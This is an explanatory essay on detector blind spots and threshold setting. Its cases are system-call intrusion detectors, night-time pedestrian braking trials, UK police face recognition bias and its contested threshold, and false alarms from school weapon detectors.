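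Stide missed the anomaly whenever the window was shorter than the anomaly, and found it otherwise. It missed an anomaly of length 2 at no window length, an anomaly of length 3 at one, and so on up to seven for length 9. The total is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 misses, a quarter of the 112 combinations of anomaly and window length. The Markov detector found the anomaly in all 112.

The edge of stide's blind region can be derived logically as well as measured. *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* (Li and Das, 2004) states a theorem that stide detects an intrusion if and only if its window is at least as long as the shortest minimal foreign sequence in the trace. A window that long will at some point cover the whole foreign sequence, and nothing in the store contains that sequence. A shorter window only covers sequences that occur in the normal record,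 because otherwise one of them would be a shorter foreign sequence. Stide is deterministic, so one run for each combination was enough.

The Markov detector's perfect result is less conclusive. Tan and Maxion built their anomalies from rare pieces because they expected this detector to respond to rarity. Even when its window was too short to cover the anomaly, the detector could react to an improbable piece. It would have had much less to react to if the anomaly had been made of common pieces. The background also contained no rare sequences, so the experiment could not measure how many false alarms the detector would raise on a real computer, where harmless rare events happen all the time.

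### Why six

The researchers then searched the New Mexico data for minimal foreign sequences. Of the 11 traces they list of attacks on sendmail, a mail program, ten contained minimal foreign sequences of length two, so almost any window would have caught them. The remaining trace, decode 1, contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. All its shorter pieces occurred in normal operation. A window of five therefore caught ten of the 11 traces, and a window of six caught them all.

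The necessary window of six depended on a single recording, decode 1, in one collection. Tan and Maxion point out that joining decode 1 to decode 2, another recording of the same type of attack, would have reduced the necessary window to two.

Tan and Maxion also tested a rival explanation from Wenke Lee and Dong Xiang, who had suggested that the right window length depends on conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next call is given the previous ones. In the New Mexico data, this uncertainty fell to almost nothing at a length of six or seven. To see whether irregularity affected stide, Tan and Maxion made 11 pairs of training and test streams, ranging from highly regular to completely random, with the same symbols and the same length. Each test stream contained one symbol that never appeared in training. Stide found it every time with no false alarms, so irregularity by itself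 made no difference. They then measured the conditional entropy of purely random data and found the same drop at six. The drop occurs because long sequences almost never repeat in a limited sample, so whatever followed a sequence once looks certain to follow it again.

The researchers acknowledge one weak point in the explanation of "six". They knew of no analysis showing that the attack had caused the six-call sequence in decode 1. The sequence may have been harmless behaviour missing from the training data. In that case, stide raised a false alarm during an attack, and everyone counted it as a detection.

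Scores averaged over a collection of data can hide a blind region. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a deliberately simple detector that looks for extreme values in each variable separately. It ranked second in a comparison with much more elaborate methods, although the differences were not statistically significant. But it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. If the ring is centred on zero, the anomaly's horizontal and vertical positions are both zero, and neither value is extreme. A tester would find this gap by planting a single point there.

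### The cost of a longer window

An operator could choose a very long window, which Tan and Maxion thought would use more computing power without affecting accuracy. Li and Das object that Tan and Maxion assume a complete record of normal behaviour, which is hard to collect and goes out of date as people use the program differently.

The same example shows the problem if the program, running normally, produces BAB. Both of its pairs are in the store, so stide raises no alarm with a window of two. With a window of three, BAB is foreign and stide raises a false alarm. That window also catches the attack ABA, but nothing in the store distinguishes the attack from the harmless sequence.

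Longer windows make this worse because the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with length. The New Mexico data contained up to 53 different calls, which allow 2,809 pairs but about 22 billion sequences of six. The largest sendmail record of normal behaviour had only about 1.8 million lines. Programs are repetitive, so most of the 22 billion sequences will never occur, but some harmless ones will first appear after training. Planted anomalies can only be used to measure misses, so to choose a window, the operator also needs to count the alarms at each length on a second recording of normal behaviour, separate from the training data. Li and Das include such a recording in their framework.

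The operator also cannot work out how long the window must be from normal data alone, because the foreign sequences appear only in attacks. Someone has to estimate how long those sequences will be in future attacks.

### Attacks that look normal

An attacker can also use a map of a detector's blind regions. In 2002, Wagner and Soto introduced the mimicry attack, an intrusion disguised so that an anomaly detector treats it as normal. They built a theoretical framework for judging how well a detector withstands such attacks, used it to break one published system, and demonstrated an attack on a working implementation.

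Tan and Maxion had raised the same possibility. An intrusion escapes stide if its trace contains only normal sequences, or if all its minimal foreign sequences are longer than the window. Their preliminary results indicated that both were possible. A longer window can catch the second kind of attack but raises more false alarms, as described above. No window length catches the first kind, so the designer has to add features that stide ignores, such as which file the program opens.

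How much effort this deserves is debatable. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, accept that mimicry can be a significant threat in some circumstances, but argue that it matters no more than false positives or the range of attacks a detector covers. Somayaji had helped develop stide, so he was not neutral. The point about false positives is still fair, because an operator who switches off a detector over false alarms loses its protection against every attack, disguised or not.

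### Adding a second detector

If every detector has a blind region, it seems sensible to run several. This practice assumes that different detectors cover different parts of the range of possible anomalies, so together they cover more than any one of them. *The Effects of Algorithmic Diversity on Anomaly Detector Performance* (Tan and Maxion, 2005) described this assumption and noted that nobody had measured the effect.

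The 2002 results show how much the choice of detectors matters. Adding the Markov detector to stide closes all 28 gaps, but adding stide to the Markov detector closes none, because stide found nothing there that the Markov detector had missed. An operator could not have predicted this just from knowing that the two used different methods.

Two detectors can share a blind spot even though they look at different features. Suppose the normal trace is again A B B A A, and one detector compares pairs while another counts how often each call appears. An attack produces A A B B A. Neither detector flags it, because all its pairs are normal and it contains three As and two Bs, like the normal trace. A window of three would have caught it, since A A B does not occur in the normal trace.

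The benefit therefore depends on whether the detectors fail on the same cases. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still do. An operator who acts on an alarm from either detector also has to handle the false alarms of both.

Zhang and Shen (2005), in *Constructing Multi-Layered Boundary to Defend Against Intrusive Anomalies*, put more weight on what each detector observes than on its algorithm. They propose combining four detectors: one for the commands that users type, one for the system's audit records, and two for system calls. Of the last two, stide checks the order of the calls and the other checks their frequency. A learning program adjusts each detector's threshold, using a reward that reflects the harm from misses and false alarms. It doesn't adjust stide's window,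 which is set during training, so it can't shrink stide's blind region. One of the other three detectors has to cover that region.

### Pedestrian braking at night

Physical trials follow the same plan, but every run takes time and results vary between runs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, ran one on automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. These systems detect a person ahead and brake if the driver doesn't. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make almost no difference on dark roads.

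Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h (25 mph) while an adult dummy crossed from the near or the far side. The crosswalk had no lighting, 10 lux or 20 lux, the level that the US government recommends. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

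- black clothes
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- white clothes

Two sides, three light levels and four outfits make 24 conditions, all with low beams. The researchers added two more with high beams, in which the dummy wore black on an unlit road. Each car had up to three runs in each condition. The researchers skipped the third run if the car had barely slowed in both of the first two, or had come almost to a full stop in both.

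| Car | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda but had usually slowed down more, so which of the two did better depends on the measure. The overall figures also average over large differences between conditions. IIHS published the average speed reduction for each outfit and light level.

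| Car | Crosswalk light | Black | Jacket | Strips | White | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | Not tested |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | Not tested |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | Not tested |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | Not tested |
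| Subaru | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | Not tested |
| Subaru | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |

At 20 lux, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% on average for a dummy in black clothes, but did not slow at all when strips were added to the same clothes. The Honda's speed reduction fell from 39% to zero. Only the strips changed between those runs, so they very likely caused the difference.

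The Subaru's only collision in 53 runs also involved the strips, at 10 lux. IIHS says that the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run, but the published averages suggest that it slowed much less. If the other 52 runs ended in a full stop, as Kidd and Spivey report, an 80% reduction in the remaining run would give an overall average above 99%, but the paper gives 98%. The 82% in the table is probably the average of about five runs, four of them full stops, which would mean that the car slowed by only about 10% in the run that ended in a collision.

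### Why the combinations matter

A smaller trial could easily have missed the pattern. If IIHS had compared outfits only on an unlit road with low beams, the Honda would have scored 0% for all four, and a tester might have concluded that clothing made no difference to it. With 10 lux of light, the same car scored 95% for white and 9% for black. If the trial had varied the light but kept the dummy in black, more light would have seemed to help both the Honda and the Mazda, but it didn't help the Mazda when the dummy wore white.

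Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A full grid can reveal it because each comparison is repeated at every level of the other factors, which doesn't happen when you change one factor at a time from a single starting point.

IIHS had already studied headlights in this way. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes an earlier trial of eight small SUVs in full darkness, each tested with high beams and with low beams. One of them relied on radar alone, which made it a useful comparison because radar needs no light. In the 2025 trial, with the dummy in black and no street lighting, switching to high beams raised the Honda's average from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

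Small differences in the table are less reliable, because each car had about four runs per combination of outfit and light, and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests. For example, the Honda's average for the dummy in white dropped from 95% to 62% as the light increased from 10 to 20 lux, but one or two bad runs could have caused that. Averages can also mislead, because 50% may mean that the car braked halfway in every run or that it stopped completely in half of them.

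### What the trial could not explain

Nobody has established why the strips defeated the Honda and Mazda systems. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated bright strips on black cloth as separate pieces instead of as a complete human figure. They conclude that either the hardware is inadequate or the algorithms handle variation in people's appearance poorly.

A track test shows what the car did, but not whether the features, the threshold or a later rule caused the failure. The manufacturers could look for the cause in their own logs.

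More trials could narrow down the cause without looking inside the system. A tester could put the same strips on the dummy in a random arrangement. If the car braked, the pattern along the limbs would probably be the cause, and if it still didn't, brightness would be more likely. The tester could also put the strips on white cloth to see whether the dark background matters.

The most important variation for practical purposes is real safety clothing. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips, but usually on bright orange or yellow material, and Kidd and Spivey leave open whether cars would detect that clothing better. Reflective clothing is also not always a problem. On an unlit road, the Mazda slowed more for the dummy in the reflective running jacket than for the one in plain black.

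### How many runs are enough

Suppose a detector misses a share p of the cases in some condition, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean series, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

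p ≈ 3/n

If a tester sees no misses in n runs, they can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is poor when n is very small, so the table also gives the exact limit.

| Runs without a miss | 3/n | Exact upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 100% | 78% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

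The Subaru had 53 runs across 26 conditions, or about two per condition. Two runs without a collision are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 78% in that condition. Pooling all 53 runs, which included one collision, lowers the limit to about 9%. But pooling assumes that the miss rate is the same in every condition, which a tester looking for blind spots cannot assume.

The same rule also gives an upper limit on the chance of success after a run of failures. The Honda and the Mazda each faced the strips in six conditions, probably at least twice in each, and never slowed. Twelve failures in a row put each car's chance of braking below about 22%.

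A few runs can thus reveal severe blind spots but can't reliably rule out milder ones. Two runs will show at least one failure 99% of the time if a car fails nine times in ten in some condition, but only 19% of the time if it fails one time in ten. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 5% in each of the 24 low-beam conditions, IIHS would have needed about 60 clean runs in each, or 1,440 for every car. A practical compromise is to try every condition two or three times, then spend the remaining runs on conditions where the results were mixed or a miss would do the most harm.

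The calculation applies only to the conditions tested. Sixty runs with one dummy on one dry track provide little evidence of how the software performs in rain, and if an unnoticed feature of the track helps the software, it will do so in every run.

### Choosing the factors

Every added factor multiplies the size of the grid. If IIHS had also tested a child dummy, a wet road and two more speeds, its 24 low-beam conditions would have become 288. Testers can save runs by testing every pair of settings at least once instead of every full combination. Four factors with three levels each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones include every pair. Such a design would include white clothing at 10 lux, though it can miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once. When a run fails, the tester has to change one factor at a time to find which ones caused it.

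The harder limit is that testers vary only the factors they think of. Tan and Maxion studied window length because earlier results had left an unanswered question about it, and Kidd and Spivey chose the strips because they help human drivers recognise a moving person. Before their study, the institute's own night-time rating test did not vary clothing. Its dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V earned "advanced", the second-highest rating.

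## Setting a threshold and counting what falls below it

The IIHS braking trial could not show how close a car's score came to the threshold. A reviewer who can get the scores can run a cheaper test than another night on the track. They collect cases with known answers, some the system should report and some it should ignore, and count how many of each it would get wrong at several thresholds.

### A worked example

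A hypothetical depot scans 10,000 parcels a day for undeclared batteries. On average, harmless parcels score 0, parcels with an ordinary battery score 3, and parcels with a less typical battery, such as a button cell, score 2. Within each group, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie within 1 point of the group's average.

Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At threshold t, the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t), and the miss rate for a group with average score μ is Φ(t − μ). Ordinary batteries have an average score of 3, so at threshold 2 their miss rate is Φ(2 − 3) = Φ(−1), or about 16%.

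| Threshold | False alarms, harmless parcels | Misses, ordinary batteries | Misses, less typical batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 84% |

Percentages make it hard to see how much work a threshold creates, so the reviewer should convert them to daily counts. Suppose ten of the 10,000 parcels contain batteries, of which nine are ordinary and one is less typical.

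| Threshold | False alarms a day | Batteries found | Batteries missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 227 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 13 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 26% |

At threshold 2, the scanner misses half of the button cells, but its average miss rate is only 19% because ordinary batteries make up nine tenths of the total. Even if the scanner missed every button cell, the average would rise only to 24%.

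To miss only 16% of the button cells, the depot would have to lower the threshold to 1, which would produce about 1,585 false alarms a day. A new feature that raised the average score of button cells from 2 to 3 would reduce misses by the same amount without adding false alarms. So although this is a threshold-level blind spot, changing the threshold may not be the best way to fix it.

### Why most alarms can be false

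At threshold 2, only about one alarm in 29 is true, even though the scanner wrongly flags just 2.3% of harmless parcels. There are 999 harmless parcels for every battery, so a small share of them still outnumbers the batteries. If p is the share of items that are targets, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

If the depot received one battery every ten days instead of ten a day, the scanner would work just as well as before, but about one alarm in 2,800 would be true at threshold 2, and one in 290 at threshold 3.

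Rare targets do not always have this effect. London's Metropolitan Police uses live face recognition cameras to look for wanted people in crowds, and few passers-by are wanted. Yet 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The false alarm rate was 0.0003%, or three in a million faces, which was low enough to keep false alerts few even though wanted people were rare. But a count of alerts does not measure how many wanted people walked past without setting one off.

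### The price of a miss

Anyone who picks a threshold implicitly judges how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the depot raised its threshold slightly from 2, it would avoid about 209 false alarms for each extra battery it missed. A slight increase from 3 would avoid only about 12 per extra miss. Staying at 2 is the best choice only if one missed battery is about as bad as 209 false alarms.

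If staff need two minutes to check a parcel, checking 209 false alarms takes about seven hours. A manager who knows how much damage a battery fire does can judge whether preventing one miss is worth that time, which is much easier than judging whether 2 is a good threshold.

### The threshold for police face searches

UK police use recognition software to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. The software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, compares a picture with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. It scores each photograph for similarity and returns the best matches above a threshold, which trained staff then examine. Forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

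The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025), the laboratory's report, describes how the test worked. The researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and some from the police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, phone and camera shots, and selfies. The researchers added a portrait of each volunteer to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

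They then ran 3,513 searches in which the database contained another photograph of the same volunteer, so a search that failed to return it was a miss. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no other photograph of the volunteer, so any match the software returned was false.

With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the features were good enough to pick a person out of 180,000. But without a threshold the software also returns its best guesses when the person isn't in the database, and the hard part is telling the two situations apart.

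The first table gives the share of searches that missed the right person, which is 100% minus the hit rate that the researchers published.

| Misses at threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
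| Black men | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

The second gives the share of searches that returned at least one false match when the person was not in the database.

| False matches at threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
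| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, almost one search in ten for a Black woman returned a false match, although the average rates were low, at 1.0% for misses and 2.7% for false matches. Splitting the results by ethnicity alone would have hidden much of this, because the false match rate for all Black volunteers was 5.5%. The rate at this threshold also varied with age. It was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

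A threshold of 0.90 removed every false match, but the software then missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. The group with the most misses was not the one that had produced the most false matches, so a reviewer who checks only one type of error can misjudge which group is worst off. The difference in misses between Black men and Black women narrowly missed statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

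News reports said that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio comes from the rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80, and the smaller figure is probably based on a single search. The ratio could easily have been 50 or 200, but false matches were clearly much more common for Black women.

A false match mainly harms someone whose photograph is in the database, because that person may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory calculated how the top-ranked false matches would divide among groups if the searches reflected the people police arrest. About 1% of the people in the arrest figures it used were Black women and 69% were white men. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the top false matches and white men 29%. The calculation still assumed a database with equal numbers from each group, so the real shares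 would differ.

### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which drew on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, the police inspectorate later gave a slightly different timeline, in which the council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month.

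At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have cut searches with a possible match from 14,000 to 3,500. Judging the decision requires knowing how many of the 10,500 lost results had included the right person. The inspectorate found that both false and successful matches declined, but no public source gives figures for how many of each were lost.

We can't tell from the laboratory's test how many of the lost leads were true matches. On the test pictures, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only 8% of true matches, which suggests that most of the lost leads were worthless. But those pictures were mostly sharp and well framed. A true match from a dark security video may score much lower, and a higher threshold would discard more of those. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test database, so each search has more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

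The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 57 positive matches or leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the same database, or 1.5%. If other forces had similar results, most possible matches produced no confirmed match or lead, even at the higher threshold. Police could have settled the question in 2024 by checking a sample of the matches that the new threshold removed.

Outsiders also don't know the current threshold, because the Home Office and the NPCC refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office does say that the software returns the true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80. If the Home Office's figure comes from the same test, the threshold is probably no higher than about 0.80, where the gaps in false matches are already large.

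### What the police and their critics say

Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, the NPCC's lead on the database, said in a statement carried by DESIblitz that the council had restored the old threshold to "best protect the public from those who could cause harm". She also expressed confidence that existing safeguards protected people from the bias. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and a match counts as intelligence that needs corroboration. On this view, a false match takes up a few minutes of staff time, while a miss can leave a dangerous person free. That argument supports a low threshold if the human checks work.

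Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches waste police time. The Information Commissioner's Office complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners concluded that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards.

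HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, published in November 2026, gives some support to the critics' doubts about the checks. Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to. A match does not meet the legal requirement for identification evidence, but a Home Office survey of database users found that about a third were wrong or unsure about this.

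The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, but one arrest shows how human checks can fail. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town he had never visited. According to Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing*, a face recognition system had flagged him, and officers had compared the pictures themselves before arresting him. Thames Valley Police wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology".

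The inspectorate also found that forces generally could not show that face searches had improved their performance, because they had not kept the necessary records. The forces may well have been right that the higher threshold made them miss valuable leads, but they had no good way to prove it.

### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same pictures. The software made no errors at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale, whereas no threshold in the Cognitec test avoided both kinds of error.

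Group differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2010, false matches affected 8.2% of searches for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for people aged 42 and over. At 7727, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men. The Home Office's statement that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias" is therefore true at particular settings. If police again lowered the threshold to get more leads, some of the differences could return. Such a change is possible, because the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that police can consider changes to the national settings as operational policy.

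The perfect score also comes from a small group of 60 Black women. Errors tend to recur with the same face, so it is safer to count people than searches. By the calculation used for the braking trials, finding no errors among 60 people is compatible with errors for up to about 5% of Black women. The pictures were again better than typical security footage.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement to enter service in 2026. By November 2026 it planned to make the replacement available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Police still use the Cognitec software. The campaign group Big Brother Watch said in November 2026 that police should not be allowed to keep using it at "biased settings" with so few safeguards.

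### Gates before the match

A picture can fail before the software compares it with anything. The software first has to find a face, then locate the eyes and other landmarks, and in some systems the picture must also pass a quality check. A picture that fails any of these steps gets no match score, so lowering the match threshold cannot turn it into a match.

An audit that leaves out rejected inputs makes the system look better than it is. If a gate rejects a share g of the targets and the matcher misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is

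g + (1 − g)m

Suppose the depot's scanner cannot read 10% of the parcels that contain ordinary batteries. At threshold 2, it misses 16% of the ones it can read, which brings the miss rate for all parcels with ordinary batteries to 24%. If it also cannot read 20% of the parcels with button cells, the miss rate for that group rises from 50% to 60%.

In the Cognitec test, the software could not extract features from one selfie of a Black man, and the researchers rightly counted the search as a miss instead of dropping it. But they also marked eye positions by hand for some of 28 pictures with odd results, including cases in which the software could not find the eyes. Operators can do the same in real use, but might not if they are hurried. The photographer also retook phone photographs that were blurred or showed the volunteer's eyes shut, and set the first ones aside. The test therefore gives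 little evidence of how often the gates fail on ordinary police images.

Inspectors found blurred photographs and pictures with several faces among the images police submitted, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relayed a Guardian report. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the data regulator has recommended that forces set and use standards for image quality. Such a standard is also a threshold that someone has to choose. A strict one would prevent some false matches, but it would also block searches for suspects who appear only in bad footage.

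Some people fail the gates however good the picture is. WIRED's *When Face Recognition Doesn't Know Your Face Is a Face* (2025) describes people with facial differences, such as birthmarks and conditions that affect the shape of the face, who cannot pass automated identity checks. One of them, Autumn Gardiner, has a genetic condition that affects her facial muscles. When she went to update her driving licence in Connecticut, the system rejected one photograph after another.

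For someone in her position, failing a gate means not getting a licence or an account, and taking another picture does not help. The usual breakdown by group would not reveal the problem. The Cognitec test covered gender, age and three ethnic groups, so its results cannot show how the software treats people with facial differences. A reviewer should recruit such people for the test, report how many fail at each gate, and check that anyone who fails can quickly reach a person who can accept them.

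### False alarms in schools

A false alarm takes two minutes of the depot staff's time, but elsewhere the consequences can be more serious. In October 2025 police handcuffed a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software connected to the school's cameras mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Omnilert supplied the software, as it had for the school in Antioch. The district's safety staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support.

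Two months later a middle school in Florida went into lockdown after a different product, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet. The principal told parents that the student had been holding it as if it were a weapon. A founder of ZeroEyes defended the alert, saying that it was better to send the police than not to. The founder was judging a false alarm to be less harmful than a missed weapon, which may be correct for a single alert. Whether it is correct overall also depends on how many such alerts a school gets and what armed officers do when they arrive.

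Frequent false alarms push operators to raise the threshold, take alerts less seriously or switch the system off. NORAD's filters kept clutter off the screens in response to the same pressure. It is not publicly known whether either of these schools changed its settings afterwards, but a third school gave up on its detector.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, which looks for hidden weapons by measuring how people and the objects they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reports that the system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. By November 2026 the school had switched it off. The maker, CurvePoint, said that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results. The school still screened people at its entrances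 with a walk-through detector.

The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI its main security system. That would have been a poor target, because accuracy combines misses and false alarms into one number, and when weapons are this rare, misses barely affect it. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 100% accurate on every day that nobody brought a weapon. If 1,000 students arrive each morning and the software wrongly flags 5% of them, staff have 50 students to search before lessons start. The school needed one target for false alarms per day and another for the share of planted test weapons that the system finds.

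A higher threshold would not have helped if guns and metal bottles disturb the signals in similar ways. CurvePoint could check this by comparing the scores of test weapons with those of bottles and binders at the same entrance.

### A checklist for thresholds

1. Who set the threshold, and who can change it? It may be the supplier's default setting, which nobody at the site ever chose. South Wales Police allows staff to lower its threshold for live face recognition only with a full written rationale, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The reviewer should ask for the record of every change, with the error rates that people expected before it and measured after it.

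2. On what data did they set it? Essex Police said it would set its live system to "0.6 or above" to treat groups fairly, but that figure came from a test of another company's algorithm, as critics pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable. Even a test of the right algorithm can mislead. The software that Essex uses found 89% of the people it should have found in a laboratory evaluation, but only 50.7% in a trial with paid actors at the force's operating threshold.

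3. For which cost of error? The answer should say how many false alarms one avoided miss is worth, and who pays for each. Police officers gain the leads from a low threshold, while the people wrongly listed bear much of the cost of the false matches. The forces' complaints reached the NPCC within weeks. People in the database had no comparable way to object, because they did not know that the threshold had changed.

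4. When did someone last check it, and for which groups? New software, a new camera or a different mix of people can all change the scores while the threshold stays the same. Police adopted the current Cognitec algorithm in 2021, and the Home Office commissioned the independent test in late 2023. Checks on individual searches have also lapsed. Only two forces in England and Wales had audited the required number of files, and seven had not appointed an auditor, LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports.

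## Finding different things that a trained model treats as the same

A threshold audit counts errors only on the kinds of cases that somebody thought to collect. Nobody has written down what learned features discard, so a reviewer has to search for it by looking for two inputs that a person would label differently but the network treats as the same. The network discards whatever differs between them, which points to a feature-level blind spot.

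### Why training lets a network ignore things

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If p is 0.99, the loss is only about 0.01, whatever evidence the network used. So once one clue separates the classes, learning a second barely reduces the loss.

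If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a network can tell them apart by the background alone, and may then label a cow on a beach as a camel. A network can also rely on texture, for example by recognising an elephant from a patch of wrinkled skin without using the animal's outline.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put each digit on its own type of textured background, so that the background revealed the answer. An ordinary network made no errors on these pictures. When the researchers paired digits and textures at random, the network got 88% wrong, close to the 90% expected from random guessing.

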